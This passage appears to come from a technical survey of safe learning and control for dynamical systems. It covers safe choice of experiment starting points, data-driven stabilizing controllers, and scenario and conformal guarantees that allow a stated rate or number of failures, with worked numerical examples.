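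### One step at a time with a linear program

For a linear system with n state variables, x(t+1) = Ax(t), the unknown is an n × n matrix A. Ahmadi and colleagues describe both the safe set and U₀ by linear inequalities. For each inequality h · x ≤ b of the safe set, a start x must satisfy

max h · Ax ≤ b,

where the maximum is over all matrices in U_k. There are infinitely many of these, so a computer cannot check them one by one.

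For a fixed x, however, finding the worst matrix is a linear program, the problem of maximizing a linear function under linear constraints. Every linear program has a dual, a minimization problem whose feasible solutions are all upper bounds on the maximum, and whose best bound equals it. A start is therefore safe if some dual solution has a value of at most b. In the scalar example, the dual condition for the upper boundary is

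x = μ₁ − μ₂ and 2μ₁ + 2μ₂ ≤ 1, with μ₁ and μ₂ at least zero.

Such numbers exist exactly when x is between −0.5 and 0.5. A single linear program over the start and the dual variables can find the safe start with the lowest objective value.

The full algorithm repeats these steps up to n times:

1. If only one matrix is left in U_k, stop, because it is the true one.
2. Find the cheapest safe start.
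3. If that start is a linear combination of earlier starts, its outcome is already predictable. Shift it slightly toward a safe start that is not such a combination.
4. If every safe start is a combination of earlier ones, report that safe learning is impossible.
5. Otherwise, run the system for one step from the chosen start and record the result.

At most n trajectories are needed because the results from n linearly independent starting points determine A. If A lies in the interior of U₀, no method can determine it from fewer than n one-step measurements. So when safe learning is possible, the safety requirement does not increase the number of measurements needed. Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues presented an earlier version of this algorithm in *Safely Learning Dynamical Systems from Short Trajectories* (2020) and noted that the system does not have to be stable.

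### What the impossibility certificate means

When the algorithm reports failure, no other choice of starts would have worked. Every safe start is a combination of those already tried, so the data already determine what happens from it. Trying more of these starts would not shrink the uncertainty set or make any new start safe. Longer trajectories would not help either, because every state along a safe trajectory could have served as a safe one-step start.

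Suppose a system has two state variables that must stay between −1 and 1. The designer has bounds on how the first variable affects the next state, but none on how the second does. If the second variable is not zero, the system leaves the safe set at the next step under some model consistent with these bounds. The second variable must therefore be zero at every safe starting point, so no number of these points can reveal its effect.

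This example depends on U₀ being unbounded. If U₀ is bounded and the origin is in the interior of the safe set, starting points close enough to the origin are safe in every direction, so one-step learning is always possible when there is no noise. A certificate of impossibility is therefore a reason for the designer to look for more prior knowledge before running further experiments.

### Why the plan may have to change during the experiment

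A cautious experimenter might choose all n starts in advance, using only U₀. Ahmadi and colleagues give an example where this fails although safe learning is possible. Both state variables must stay between 1 and 3. The diagonal entries of A are between 1 and 2, the others are between 0 and 1, and the true system is

x₁(t+1) = x₁(t), x₂(t+1) = x₁(t) + x₂(t).

At first, the only safe start is (1, 1). Any larger value could push a variable above 3, and repeating (1, 1) gives the same result.

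That result is (1, 2), which fixes the first row of A and requires the entries of the second row to add up to 2. The start (2, 1) is now safe because, under the remaining models, the next state is (2, y) with y between 2 and 3. Under the original uncertainty, the first variable could have reached 5. The observed value of y is 3, which determines the rest of A.

The example shows that using new data immediately can be necessary, but nobody could run it on a real machine because the experimenter would have to place the system with perfect accuracy. Even a start at (1.01, 1) could end at 3.02. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore look for sets of safe starts that leave room for error in every direction.

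Using new data to choose starting points also lowers the cost when advance planning is possible. In one simulation, four state variables had to stay between −1 and 1, and each entry of A could be anything from −4 to 4. The absolute values of the four starting values could therefore add up to at most 0.25 in the first experiment. The cost was lower for larger starting values of the first two variables. Four starts planned in advance had a total cost of −1, compared with −1.64 for the adaptive algorithm. Even with A known, the total could not have been lower than −2.23. Over 100 random versions, the average total was −0.77 with advance planning and −1.22 with the adaptive algorithm.

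### Fewer resets with longer trajectories

Each reset takes time, so an experimenter may prefer to let the system run longer. A two-step trajectory shows where A sends the start and the state after it, so it gives two measurements. For all matrices except a negligible set, n/2 trajectories, rounded up, are then enough. The identity matrix is one exception, because the state never moves and the second step repeats the first. The algorithm adds a small random shift to each start and requires the set of initially safe starts to have room in every direction.

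Checking two-step safety is harder because the state after two steps, A²x, contains products of A's unknown entries. If U₀ is an ellipsoid, the S-lemma turns each worst-case condition into a matrix inequality. A semidefinite program, which generalizes a linear program to such inequalities, then finds the exact set of safe starts. Ahmadi and colleagues do not expect an exact and efficient method for three or more steps.

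When the trajectory can run forever, deciding whether a starting point is safe is NP-hard even if the matrix is known. The method therefore computes a smaller set of starting points that are certainly safe. For every candidate matrix, the program must find an ellipsoid that contains the starting point, fits inside the safe set, and is forward invariant under that matrix. One trajectory from a random starting point in the computed set is generically enough to learn A.

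| Each start must be safe for | Prior knowledge of A | Trajectories that suffice | Trajectories for n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | Linear inequalities | n, if safe learning is possible | 10 |
| Two steps | An ellipsoid | n/2, rounded up, generically | 5 |
| An unlimited run | Linear inequalities that allow only stable matrices | 1, generically | 1 |

With ten state variables, the experimenter needs ten measured steps in every row of the table, and only the number of resets changes. Later steps can be less informative. If the state shrinks by half at every step, it is 512 times smaller by the start of the tenth, so a sensor error that was negligible at first may hide the motion.

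The single-trajectory result requires strong prior knowledge: every matrix in U₀ must be stable, meaning that the state eventually shrinks to zero. A condition close to this is unavoidable, because if even one candidate is unstable, almost every starting point eventually leaves a bounded safe set under that candidate. If the system is unstable without control, the designer must already have a controller that stabilizes every candidate. In the running example, if the drift is ax with a between 0 and 5 and the input matrix is 1, u = −6x is such a controller. One run would then reveal a, but the controller would have kept the system safe without that information.

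In a simulated comparison with two state variables, the cost of starting a trajectory was 3 minus the first coordinate of its starting point. Learning the system took two one-step trajectories at a total cost of 3.15, one two-step trajectory at 1.93, or one trajectory that was safe forever at 2.01. The one-step method had the highest cost mainly because it incurred the constant 3 twice. Requiring safety forever instead of for two steps raised the cost by only 4 percent.

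### Knowledge about the structure of the system

Knowing that the matrix has a special structure can enlarge the set of safe first starts. In the four-variable simulation, a start with four equal values is safe only if each value is at most 0.0625. If the designer also knows that at most two of the 16 entries of A are nonzero, but not which two, the limit doubles to 0.125. A linear program can still find the safe starts exactly, because a linear function has the same worst case over these matrices as over their convex hull, which has a simple description.

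Ahmadi and colleagues obtain similar results for low-rank matrices and for permutation matrices, which only reorder the state variables. The permutation case needs no further bound because repeated reordering is still a reordering, so a start that is safe for one step under every permutation is safe forever. Knowing that a matrix is sparse or has low rank doesn't help unless its entries are also bounded, since one large entry can push the state out of the safe region.

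### Noise, nonlinear terms and control inputs

If every measurement error has a known bound, a linear program still finds the exact set of one-step safe starts, but n measurements no longer determine A. In the scalar example, suppose readings can be off by 0.1 and the result of the start at 0.5 happens to be read correctly. Then a must lie between 1.3 and 1.7, so starts up to 0.588 are known to be safe, compared with 0.667 without noise. Starting near the origin is safe, but noise can make the result useless. A start at 0.05 would leave every value of a from −0.5 to 2 possible, so the set of known safe starts would not grow.

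Disturbances to the system itself also shrink the set. A disturbance of up to 0.1 lowers the initial limit in the scalar example from 0.5 to 0.45. The one-step method handles both disturbances and measurement noise. The method for unlimited runs handles only measurement noise, and the two-step method handles neither.

The one-step method can also allow a nonlinear term:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + g(x(t)).

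The designer knows only a limit on the size of g, which may grow with distance from the origin. The exact set of safe starts can be found with a second-order cone program, another type of problem that can be solved efficiently. This limit is less informative than a Lipschitz constant, because measuring g at one state does not restrict its value at any other state. In the scalar example, if g can be as large as 0.1, even knowing a = 1.5 exactly extends the safe starts only to 0.6, apart from starts already tried.

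The experimenter can still fit a model of g, but nothing guarantees that it is correct. In a simulation with four state variables, Ahmadi and colleagues fitted quadratic functions to eight safe measurements. The typical prediction error was 0.26 with ordinary least squares and 0.085 when the fit was constrained to be consistent with the prior knowledge. After 30 measurements, the set of safe starts was close to the set for an exactly known A.

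For runs of unlimited length, the nonlinear term must be small enough not to destabilize any candidate. One candidate matrix in the example has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.45 elsewhere, so some states shrink by only 5 percent per step. A nonlinear term equal to 5.5 percent of the state makes them grow instead. When the nonlinear term was limited to 4 percent of the state, the method still found a useful set of safe starting points, but with a limit of 6 percent only the origin was safe.

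When the system has control inputs, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), the experimenter chooses both the starting point and the action. If safe learning is possible, it takes at most n measurements plus one for each input. An action can also make more starting points safe. In the scalar example with a between 1 and 2 and B = 1, starting points up to 0.5 are safe without any action, but with u = −1.5x it is safe to start anywhere in the safe set. This extension covers only linear systems and one step at a time.

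### What choosing the start requires

These trajectory counts assume that someone can put the system into a chosen state, release it, and catch it again. A technician can do this with a pendulum or a robot arm on a bench. But an experiment on a quadrotor in mid-flight has to start from its current state, because moving it to another one already requires a controller for the unknown dynamics. The running example is a ten-thousandth from its boundary, so it allows no choice of starting state.

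An unlimited run comes closest to this situation because it needs only one start. The current state must still lie in the certified set, and every candidate must be stable under the current controller. The conditions apply only at the time steps, so a physical system could leave the safe set between steps and return unnoticed.

### Controlling a system with too little data to identify it

Controlling a system may not require learning its whole matrix. For linear systems with n state variables and p inputs, *On the sample complexity of stabilizing linear dynamical systems from data* (Werner and Peherstorfer, 2022) proves that n well-chosen samples can be enough to construct a stabilizing controller, while identifying A and B takes at least n + p.

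Suppose x(t+1) = ax(t) + bu(t), with both a and b unknown. In the only recorded sample, the state was 0.5, the action was −0.65 and the next state was 0.1. Since the system is linear, applying u = −1.3x at any state makes the next state 0.2x. The designer can therefore stabilize the system without knowing whether a = 1.5 and b = 1, or a = 2.8 and b = 2, both of which fit the sample.

The same reasoning works with more variables. If the current state is a combination of recorded states, the controller applies the same combination of recorded actions. The next state is then the same combination of recorded next states, under every model that fits the data. The recorded states must span the whole state space, which takes at least n samples. With n − 1, the recorded states miss some direction, and a system that fits the data could be unstable in that direction.

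But n samples do not always suffice. If the recorded action had been 0.1 instead of −0.65, the next state would have been 0.85, and a controller imitating that action would multiply the state by 1.7 at every step. With exactly n samples, the recorded actions must already define a stabilizing controller. An extra sample gives the designer some freedom. In one of Werner and Peherstorfer's examples, with three dimensions and two inputs, the system started at zero, so the first sample showed the effect of an action alone. The controller could then add a suitable multiple of that action. Four samples were enough, while identifying the system would have taken five.

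Werner and Peherstorfer's largest example is a simulated fluid flow behind a cylinder, with 6,618 variables and six inputs. The motion stays close to a subspace with 123 dimensions, and 125 samples gave a stabilizing controller. Identifying a model of the same reduced size would have needed 129, so skipping identification saved only four samples. Most of the saving came from reducing the dimension, since a model of all 6,618 variables would need at least 6,624. Werner and Peherstorfer had already used 180 other samples to find the subspace, and they collected the 125 by restarting the simulation from chosen states.

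Their method does not keep the system safe during data collection. When a trajectory diverged, they restarted it. The resulting controller may not be safe either, because a stable system can move far from its equilibrium before it settles. For example, suppose x₁ changes to 0.5x₁ + 10x₂ at each step and x₂ to 0.5x₂. This system is stable, but it moves from (0, 0.2) to (2, 0.1), which is unsafe if x₁ must not exceed 1. *An adaptive data sampling strategy for stabilizing dynamical systems via controller inference* (2025) also has stabilization as its goal.

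With n well-chosen, noise-free samples, the designer knows the controlled system's dynamics exactly and can check whether they map the safe set into itself. With fewer than n samples and no other limit on the dynamics, the state may have a component in a direction the samples don't cover. If it does, then for any bounded safe set, some model that fits the data moves the state outside that set in one step.

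### An invariant set from one noisy experiment

Noise makes this check harder because many models remain possible. Luppi, Bisoffi and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven design of safe control for polynomial systems*, design a controller that works for all of them. They assume that the drift and input matrix are polynomials with known terms and unknown coefficients, and that the disturbance during the experiment has a known bound. The method has three steps:

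1. For each measurement, find all coefficients that could have produced it with a disturbance within the bound.
2. Enclose the coefficients consistent with every measurement in a matrix ellipsoid, a version of an ellipsoid for matrices, and make it as small as possible.
3. Search for a controller and a set inside the safety limits such that, for every matrix in the ellipsoid, the state moves inward everywhere on the set's boundary.

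In the running example, suppose the designer knows only that dx/dt = ax + bu, with disturbances of up to 0.01. At x = 0.10, the measured velocity is 0.15 with no action and 0.05 with an action of −0.10. These data put a between 1.4 and 1.6 and b between 0.8 and 1.2. The controller u = −1.75x prevents outward motion for every pair (a, b) consistent with the data, although u = −1.5x would be enough for the true system. The smallest ellipse around these pairs also contains some inconsistent ones, so designing for the whole ellipse raises the gain from 1.75 to about 1.78. This makes the controller slightly more cautious but cannot make it unsafe, because the ellipse includes every consistent pair.

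The third step searches over polynomials that a computer can certify as sums of squares, and thus as never negative. Since the set and the controller depend on each other, the algorithm alternates between improving each one. It may find no solution even if a safe controller exists.

Unlike Werner and Peherstorfer's method, this one needs at least as much data as identification. Its second step has a solution only if the measurements vary in as many independent directions as each equation has unknown coefficients. With two state variables, every term up to the third degree except a constant, and one action with a constant effect, that means at least ten measurements. The method also doesn't protect the experiment itself, so the designer needs another way to keep it safe, such as choosing the starting points as described above.

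The basic guarantee also assumes that the disturbance disappears once the controller is running. For the guarantee to hold under a continuing disturbance, the state must move inward at the boundary at least as fast as the disturbance can push it outward. Luppi and colleagues show how to add this condition to the search.

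## Guarantees that permit a stated number or rate of failures

Most of the zero-violation guarantees so far depend on a bound known in advance, such as a limit on the drift, a Lipschitz constant or the size of a disturbance. A designer who can tolerate some failures can often count past outcomes instead, but must then assume how future outcomes relate to past ones.

### Counting failure-free trials

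Suppose a team runs a finished controller N times, in independent trials under the same conditions, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were ε, the probability of this result would be (1 − ε)^N. For ε = 0.01, this probability first falls below 5 percent at N = 299. After 299 trials without a failure, the team can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 percent.

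The calculation needs no model of the dynamics, but it requires many trials when the failure limit is low. A limit of 0.1 percent takes 2,995 trials, and one in a million takes about 3 million. If the team plans to accept one failure in the test, the 1 percent limit takes 473 trials instead of 299. The controller must also stay the same throughout the test, so these counts do not apply to a policy that is still learning.

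### Tuning a controller on the same trials

A team needs more trials if it adjusts the controller to fit them. Suppose a factory makes many copies of the system in the running example, each with drift ax and its own value of a. The controller u = −kx is safe on a machine if k is at least a. The team measures a on N randomly chosen machines and sets k to the largest value it finds. A new machine is then unsafe only if its a is larger than all N measured values.

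Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, solve the general problem. A designer picks the best values of d free parameters that satisfy the constraints from N independent random samples, called scenarios. If each constraint is convex in the parameters, the probability that the resulting design fails on more than a fraction ε of new scenarios is at most

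Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i), with i running from 0 to d − 1.

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i scenarios out of N. The factory's controller has one parameter, so the sum is (1 − ε)^N, and 299 machines are again enough to guarantee a failure rate of at most 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. Each additional parameter increases the number of scenarios needed by as much as accepting one more failure would in a test of a fixed controller, so two parameters require 473 scenarios.

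In Campi and Garatti's example, the designer draws the narrowest strip that contains 1,650 random points in a plane, choosing its slope, height and width. With ε = 0.01 and these three parameters, the formula gives a probability of at most about 0.00001 that the strip misses more than 1 percent of the distribution. An earlier bound gave 48.4 for the same case, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. With ten parameters, the new formula requires 2,942 scenarios for the same confidence, compared with 8,675 under the earlier bound.

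Raising the confidence level takes far fewer additional scenarios than lowering the permitted failure rate. For one parameter and a failure rate of ε = 0.01, raising confidence from 95 to 99.999 percent increases the number of scenarios N only from 299 to 1,146. But N grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, and the convexity condition excludes most neural network policies.

### Turning past errors into an error bound

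Conformal prediction applies the same kind of counting to the errors of a model. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey its uses in control. The method works with any predictor, including a neural network:

1. Collect K calibration samples that the predictor was not trained on, and compute a score for each, such as the size of the prediction error.
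2. Choose a permitted error level δ and sort the scores.
3. Use the score in position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the bound on the next error.

The next error exceeds this bound with probability at most δ if the K + 1 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Independent samples from one distribution are exchangeable. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank, so it is the largest with probability 1/(K + 1) if there are no ties.

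This probability is also the smallest error level the method can reach. With 19 samples, the largest score gives an error level of 5 percent. With 18 samples, step 3 requires the 19th smallest score for that level, which does not exist, so the bound is infinite. An error level of 1 percent requires 99 samples.

A safety filter can use the bound as a margin. If the score is the amount by which the model overestimated the next value of the barrier function, the filter accepts an action only when the predicted value is at least the bound. However, the margin changes which actions the system takes, so calibration scores recorded under a different controller may not be exchangeable with the new ones.

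With 99 samples, the 1 percent error rate is an average over all the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. For a particular set of 99 samples, the true error rate is above 1 percent with probability 0.99⁹⁹, or 37 percent. Reducing that probability to 5 percent takes 299 samples, the same as the number of trials needed earlier.

O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025), in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization*, prove that a conformal bound is a scenario design with a single parameter, the smallest number at least as large as every score. If a designer with d parameters discards r of m scenarios by their procedure, the average violation probability is at most (r + d)/(m + 1). With d = 1, using all of 99 scores and discarding the largest of 199 both limit this probability to 1 percent, but the larger set makes the conformal bound less sensitive to one extreme error.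 *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) extends this interpretation to more general ways of discarding scenarios.

An error level per step, like the moment-by-moment safety limits discussed earlier, gives little assurance about a whole run. A designer can instead score each run by its largest error, but then needs 99 complete runs for a 1 percent level. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) also gives a probabilistic guarantee for whole runs, by combining conformal error bounds with a calculation of every state the system could reach within a finite time.

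### Why one run does not supply exchangeable samples

The order of the states in a single run matters, because each state depends on the last. Suppose the model in the running example has a drift of 1.2x instead of 1.5x, so its velocity error is 0.3 times the distance from zero. As the state moves outward from 0.1, the error keeps growing, so a bound based on the last 19 errors is too low at every step instead of at one step in 20. Learning also breaks exchangeability, because the model and the policy change as data arrive.

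Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, handle such data by adjusting the error level after each prediction:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − miss(t)).

Here α is the target error level, α(t) is the level used at step t, and γ is a step size. The value of miss(t) is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the level, which widens the next bound, and a correct prediction raises it slightly. For any sequence of data, even one that an adversary chooses, the fraction of misses after T steps differs from α by at most

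(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ)/(Tγ).

With α and α(1) at 0.05 and γ = 0.005, this is 191/T. After 1,000 steps, as many as 24 percent of the predictions could still be misses. Coming within one percentage point of the target takes 19,100 steps. A γ of 0.05 cuts this to 2,000, but the bound then fluctuates more. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies how much cumulative error results from enforcing such an average.

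The misses can also cluster. With the original settings and a long record of past errors, each miss lowers the level by 0.00475, so 11 misses can occur in a row before the level falls below zero. The nominal controller in the running example leaves the safe set after about four sampling intervals.

Once the level is below zero, the method makes the bound infinite, which guarantees that the next prediction is correct. This is harmless for a forecaster, but it makes a safety filter reject every action. The step counts as a success in the statistics even if the system crashes during it, so the filter needs a backup action whose safety is established separately.

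### Adaptive bounds in safe reinforcement learning

*Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2025) combines adaptive bounds with a barrier filter. The designer supplies an approximate model of the robot and a small, safely collected data set. In each episode, the learner fits the difference between this model and the real motion, then plans with a randomly drawn plausible version of that difference, which makes the robot explore. The filter then picks the action nearest to the planned one for which the predicted barrier inequality holds by at least the conformal margin. The conformal score is the gap between the predicted and actual values of that inequality, so the method works with any model of the dynamics.

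The experiments used simulations of a mobile robot near an obstacle and a pendulum whose assumed mass and length were wrong. Each of three kinds of model was tested in 10 learning runs of 50 episodes. With the conformal margin, the barrier function stayed positive throughout, while versions without the margin left the safe set. This is good evidence that the margin helps, but 10 runs without a failure only show, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about 26 percent of such runs would fail.

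The theory is weaker than it appears because the safety theorem treats the adaptive bound as correct with probability 1 − α at every step, whereas Gibbs and Candès prove only a long-run average for arbitrary data. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) states the missing condition explicitly. Its safety bound assumes that the actual miss rate stays close to the target over time.

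*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger test. With a target failure rate of 2 percent, the learner stayed safe in all 100 repetitions on a simulated pole balanced on a cart and in 98 of 100 on a quadrotor. Without the conformal margin, the same filter was safe in 19 repetitions on the cart and none on the quadrotor. By the counting argument, the results with the margin limit the failure rate to about 3 percent for the cart and 6 percent for the quadrotor, which is not enough to confirm the 2 percent target. The target also applies to single steps, while the repetitions are entire learning processes.

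In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) give what they call a soft guarantee. A neural network estimates how safe each proposed action is, and the filter switches to a learned, uncertified backup policy when the estimate minus an adaptive margin is too low. The guarantee is that, in the long run, at most a chosen fraction of the estimates overstate safety by more than the margin.

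On a simulated driving task with 1,000 steps per run, the car averaged 140 unsafe steps with a fixed threshold and 20 with the adaptive filter at α = 0.1. It reached 1.16 goals per run with the fixed threshold, 0.80 with the adaptive filter, and 5.92 with no filter. Huriot and colleagues counted a step as unsafe when the learned safety estimate was negative, so the unsafe-step counts are not collision counts.

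### Discarding an action after its first damage

A learner without a model can also limit its failures by never repeating an action that has caused damage. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, study a learner that chooses among K actions and observes only whether each use caused damage. Action a causes damage with an unknown probability μₐ and is unsafe if μₐ is above zero. The learner discards an action the first time it causes damage, so it never discards a safe one.

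An unsafe action takes 1/μₐ uses on average to cause damage. The expected number of times the learner uses an unsafe action (its expected exposure) is therefore at most the sum of 1/μₐ over the unsafe actions, however the learner chooses among the remaining actions.

Suppose 3 of 10 actions are unsafe, and each use of an unsafe action has a 0.1 probability of causing damage. The expected exposure, or number of uses of unsafe actions, is then at most 3 × 10 = 30. At most three of those uses cause damage, because each unsafe action is removed the first time it causes damage. If the probability were 0.001, the expected exposure could reach 3,000, but there would still be at most three damaging events.

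For a learner that chooses uniformly among the remaining actions, Castellano and colleagues give this upper bound on the expected number of rounds until it has discarded all M unsafe actions:

(M + (K − M) ln(M + 1))/μ_low,

where μ_low is a lower bound on the damage probabilities of the unsafe actions. In the example, this gives about 127 rounds. But the bound is too low, because the last step of the proof assumes that 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M is less than ln(M + 1), when it is actually greater. The correct expectation follows directly from the example. The chance of damage per round is 0.03 with three unsafe actions left, 0.1 × 2/9 with two, and 0.0125 with one. The waiting times are 33, 45 and 80 rounds, or about 158 in total. Detection still takes a finite time on average, and the exposure bound is unaffected.

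The learner cannot tell when it has finished unless it knows how many actions are unsafe or how small μₐ can be. An action that has caused no damage in 299 uses might still have a damage probability of almost 1 percent.

A learner that discards every action that ever causes damage may have none left. Castellano and colleagues therefore also allow a damage rate up to a chosen limit and use a sequential test. After each use of an action, the test compares how well two candidate damage rates fit the action's record. Suppose the limit is 10 percent, and the learner accepts a 5 percent chance of wrongly discarding an action whose damage rate is 5 percent or lower. The learner then discards an action just above the limit after about 150 uses on average. Accepting a higher chance of wrongly discarding such a low-damage action reduces this number.

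### Damage that comes later

In a Markov decision process, an action may cause no damage itself but lead to a state where damage is unavoidable. Castellano and colleagues therefore have the learner mark a state-action pair as unsafe if it causes damage or leads to a state where every action is already marked. A pair is safe only if some policy can follow it with no chance of damage, which is stricter than the limit on expected cost in a CMDP.

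The expected number of samples needed to find all unsafe pairs is at most

(L + 1)(SA/ρ) ln(SA + 1),

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, L is the longest delay before damage can appear, and ρ is the smallest nonzero transition probability. With ten states, four actions, a delay of 3 and ρ = 0.1, this is about 5,900. The proof builds on the flawed detection bound, so the true figure may be somewhat higher. It would still be far below the 4 million queries for a nearly optimal policy in the earlier example with the same numbers of states and actions. A single damaging event is enough to mark a pair, whereas choosing the best policy requires accurate averages.

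However, the theorem assumes a generative model. On a real machine, the learner would have to recover from every damaging event.

In the reported experiment, a simulated robot moves around a square room with an obstacle in the middle. The learner first spent two million episodes finding unsafe pairs, with each episode starting from a random position and ending at the first collision. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then learned to reach a goal while avoiding those pairs. It succeeded in all 100 test runs at every stage shown. Without this information, the same algorithm succeeded in only 49 after 20,000 episodes and still only 49 after 50,000. The comparison does not count the two million earlier episodes, so it shows that knowing the unsafe pairs helps, but not that the method needs less data overall.

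### Choosing which failures to accept

These guarantees allow very different numbers of failures over 10,000 uses of a system:

| Guarantee | Failures allowed in 10,000 uses | When it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A failure rate of at most 1 percent | About 100 on average, and more with further use | Many similar machines, each replaceable at a known cost |
| A finite count, with 3 unsafe actions | 3 in total | Damage is repairable and the same actions stay unsafe |
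| An average miss rate of 1 percent over time, with γ = 0.005 | Up to about 300 misses, possibly in clusters | Long operation in which a miss is mild and reversible |

A guarantee that limits the failure rate suits a delivery company that can insure its robots, but it gives the owner of a single robot little protection if that robot is unusual. In the factory example, a machine whose a is larger than k leaves the safe set whenever it starts away from zero, even if 99 percent of the other machines never do.

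A guarantee of finitely many failures suits a workshop that tests grips on cheap parts, where a broken part ends only one trial, not the whole project. The guarantee fails if the dynamics change, because a previously safe action can start to cause damage and the learner never reconsiders a discarded action.

A guarantee on the average miss rate over time suits a building controller that may occasionally let a room get slightly too warm. On an aircraft, the misses could all come during one landing, so an adaptive margin should only adjust how cautiously the aircraft flies within limits that another method enforces.
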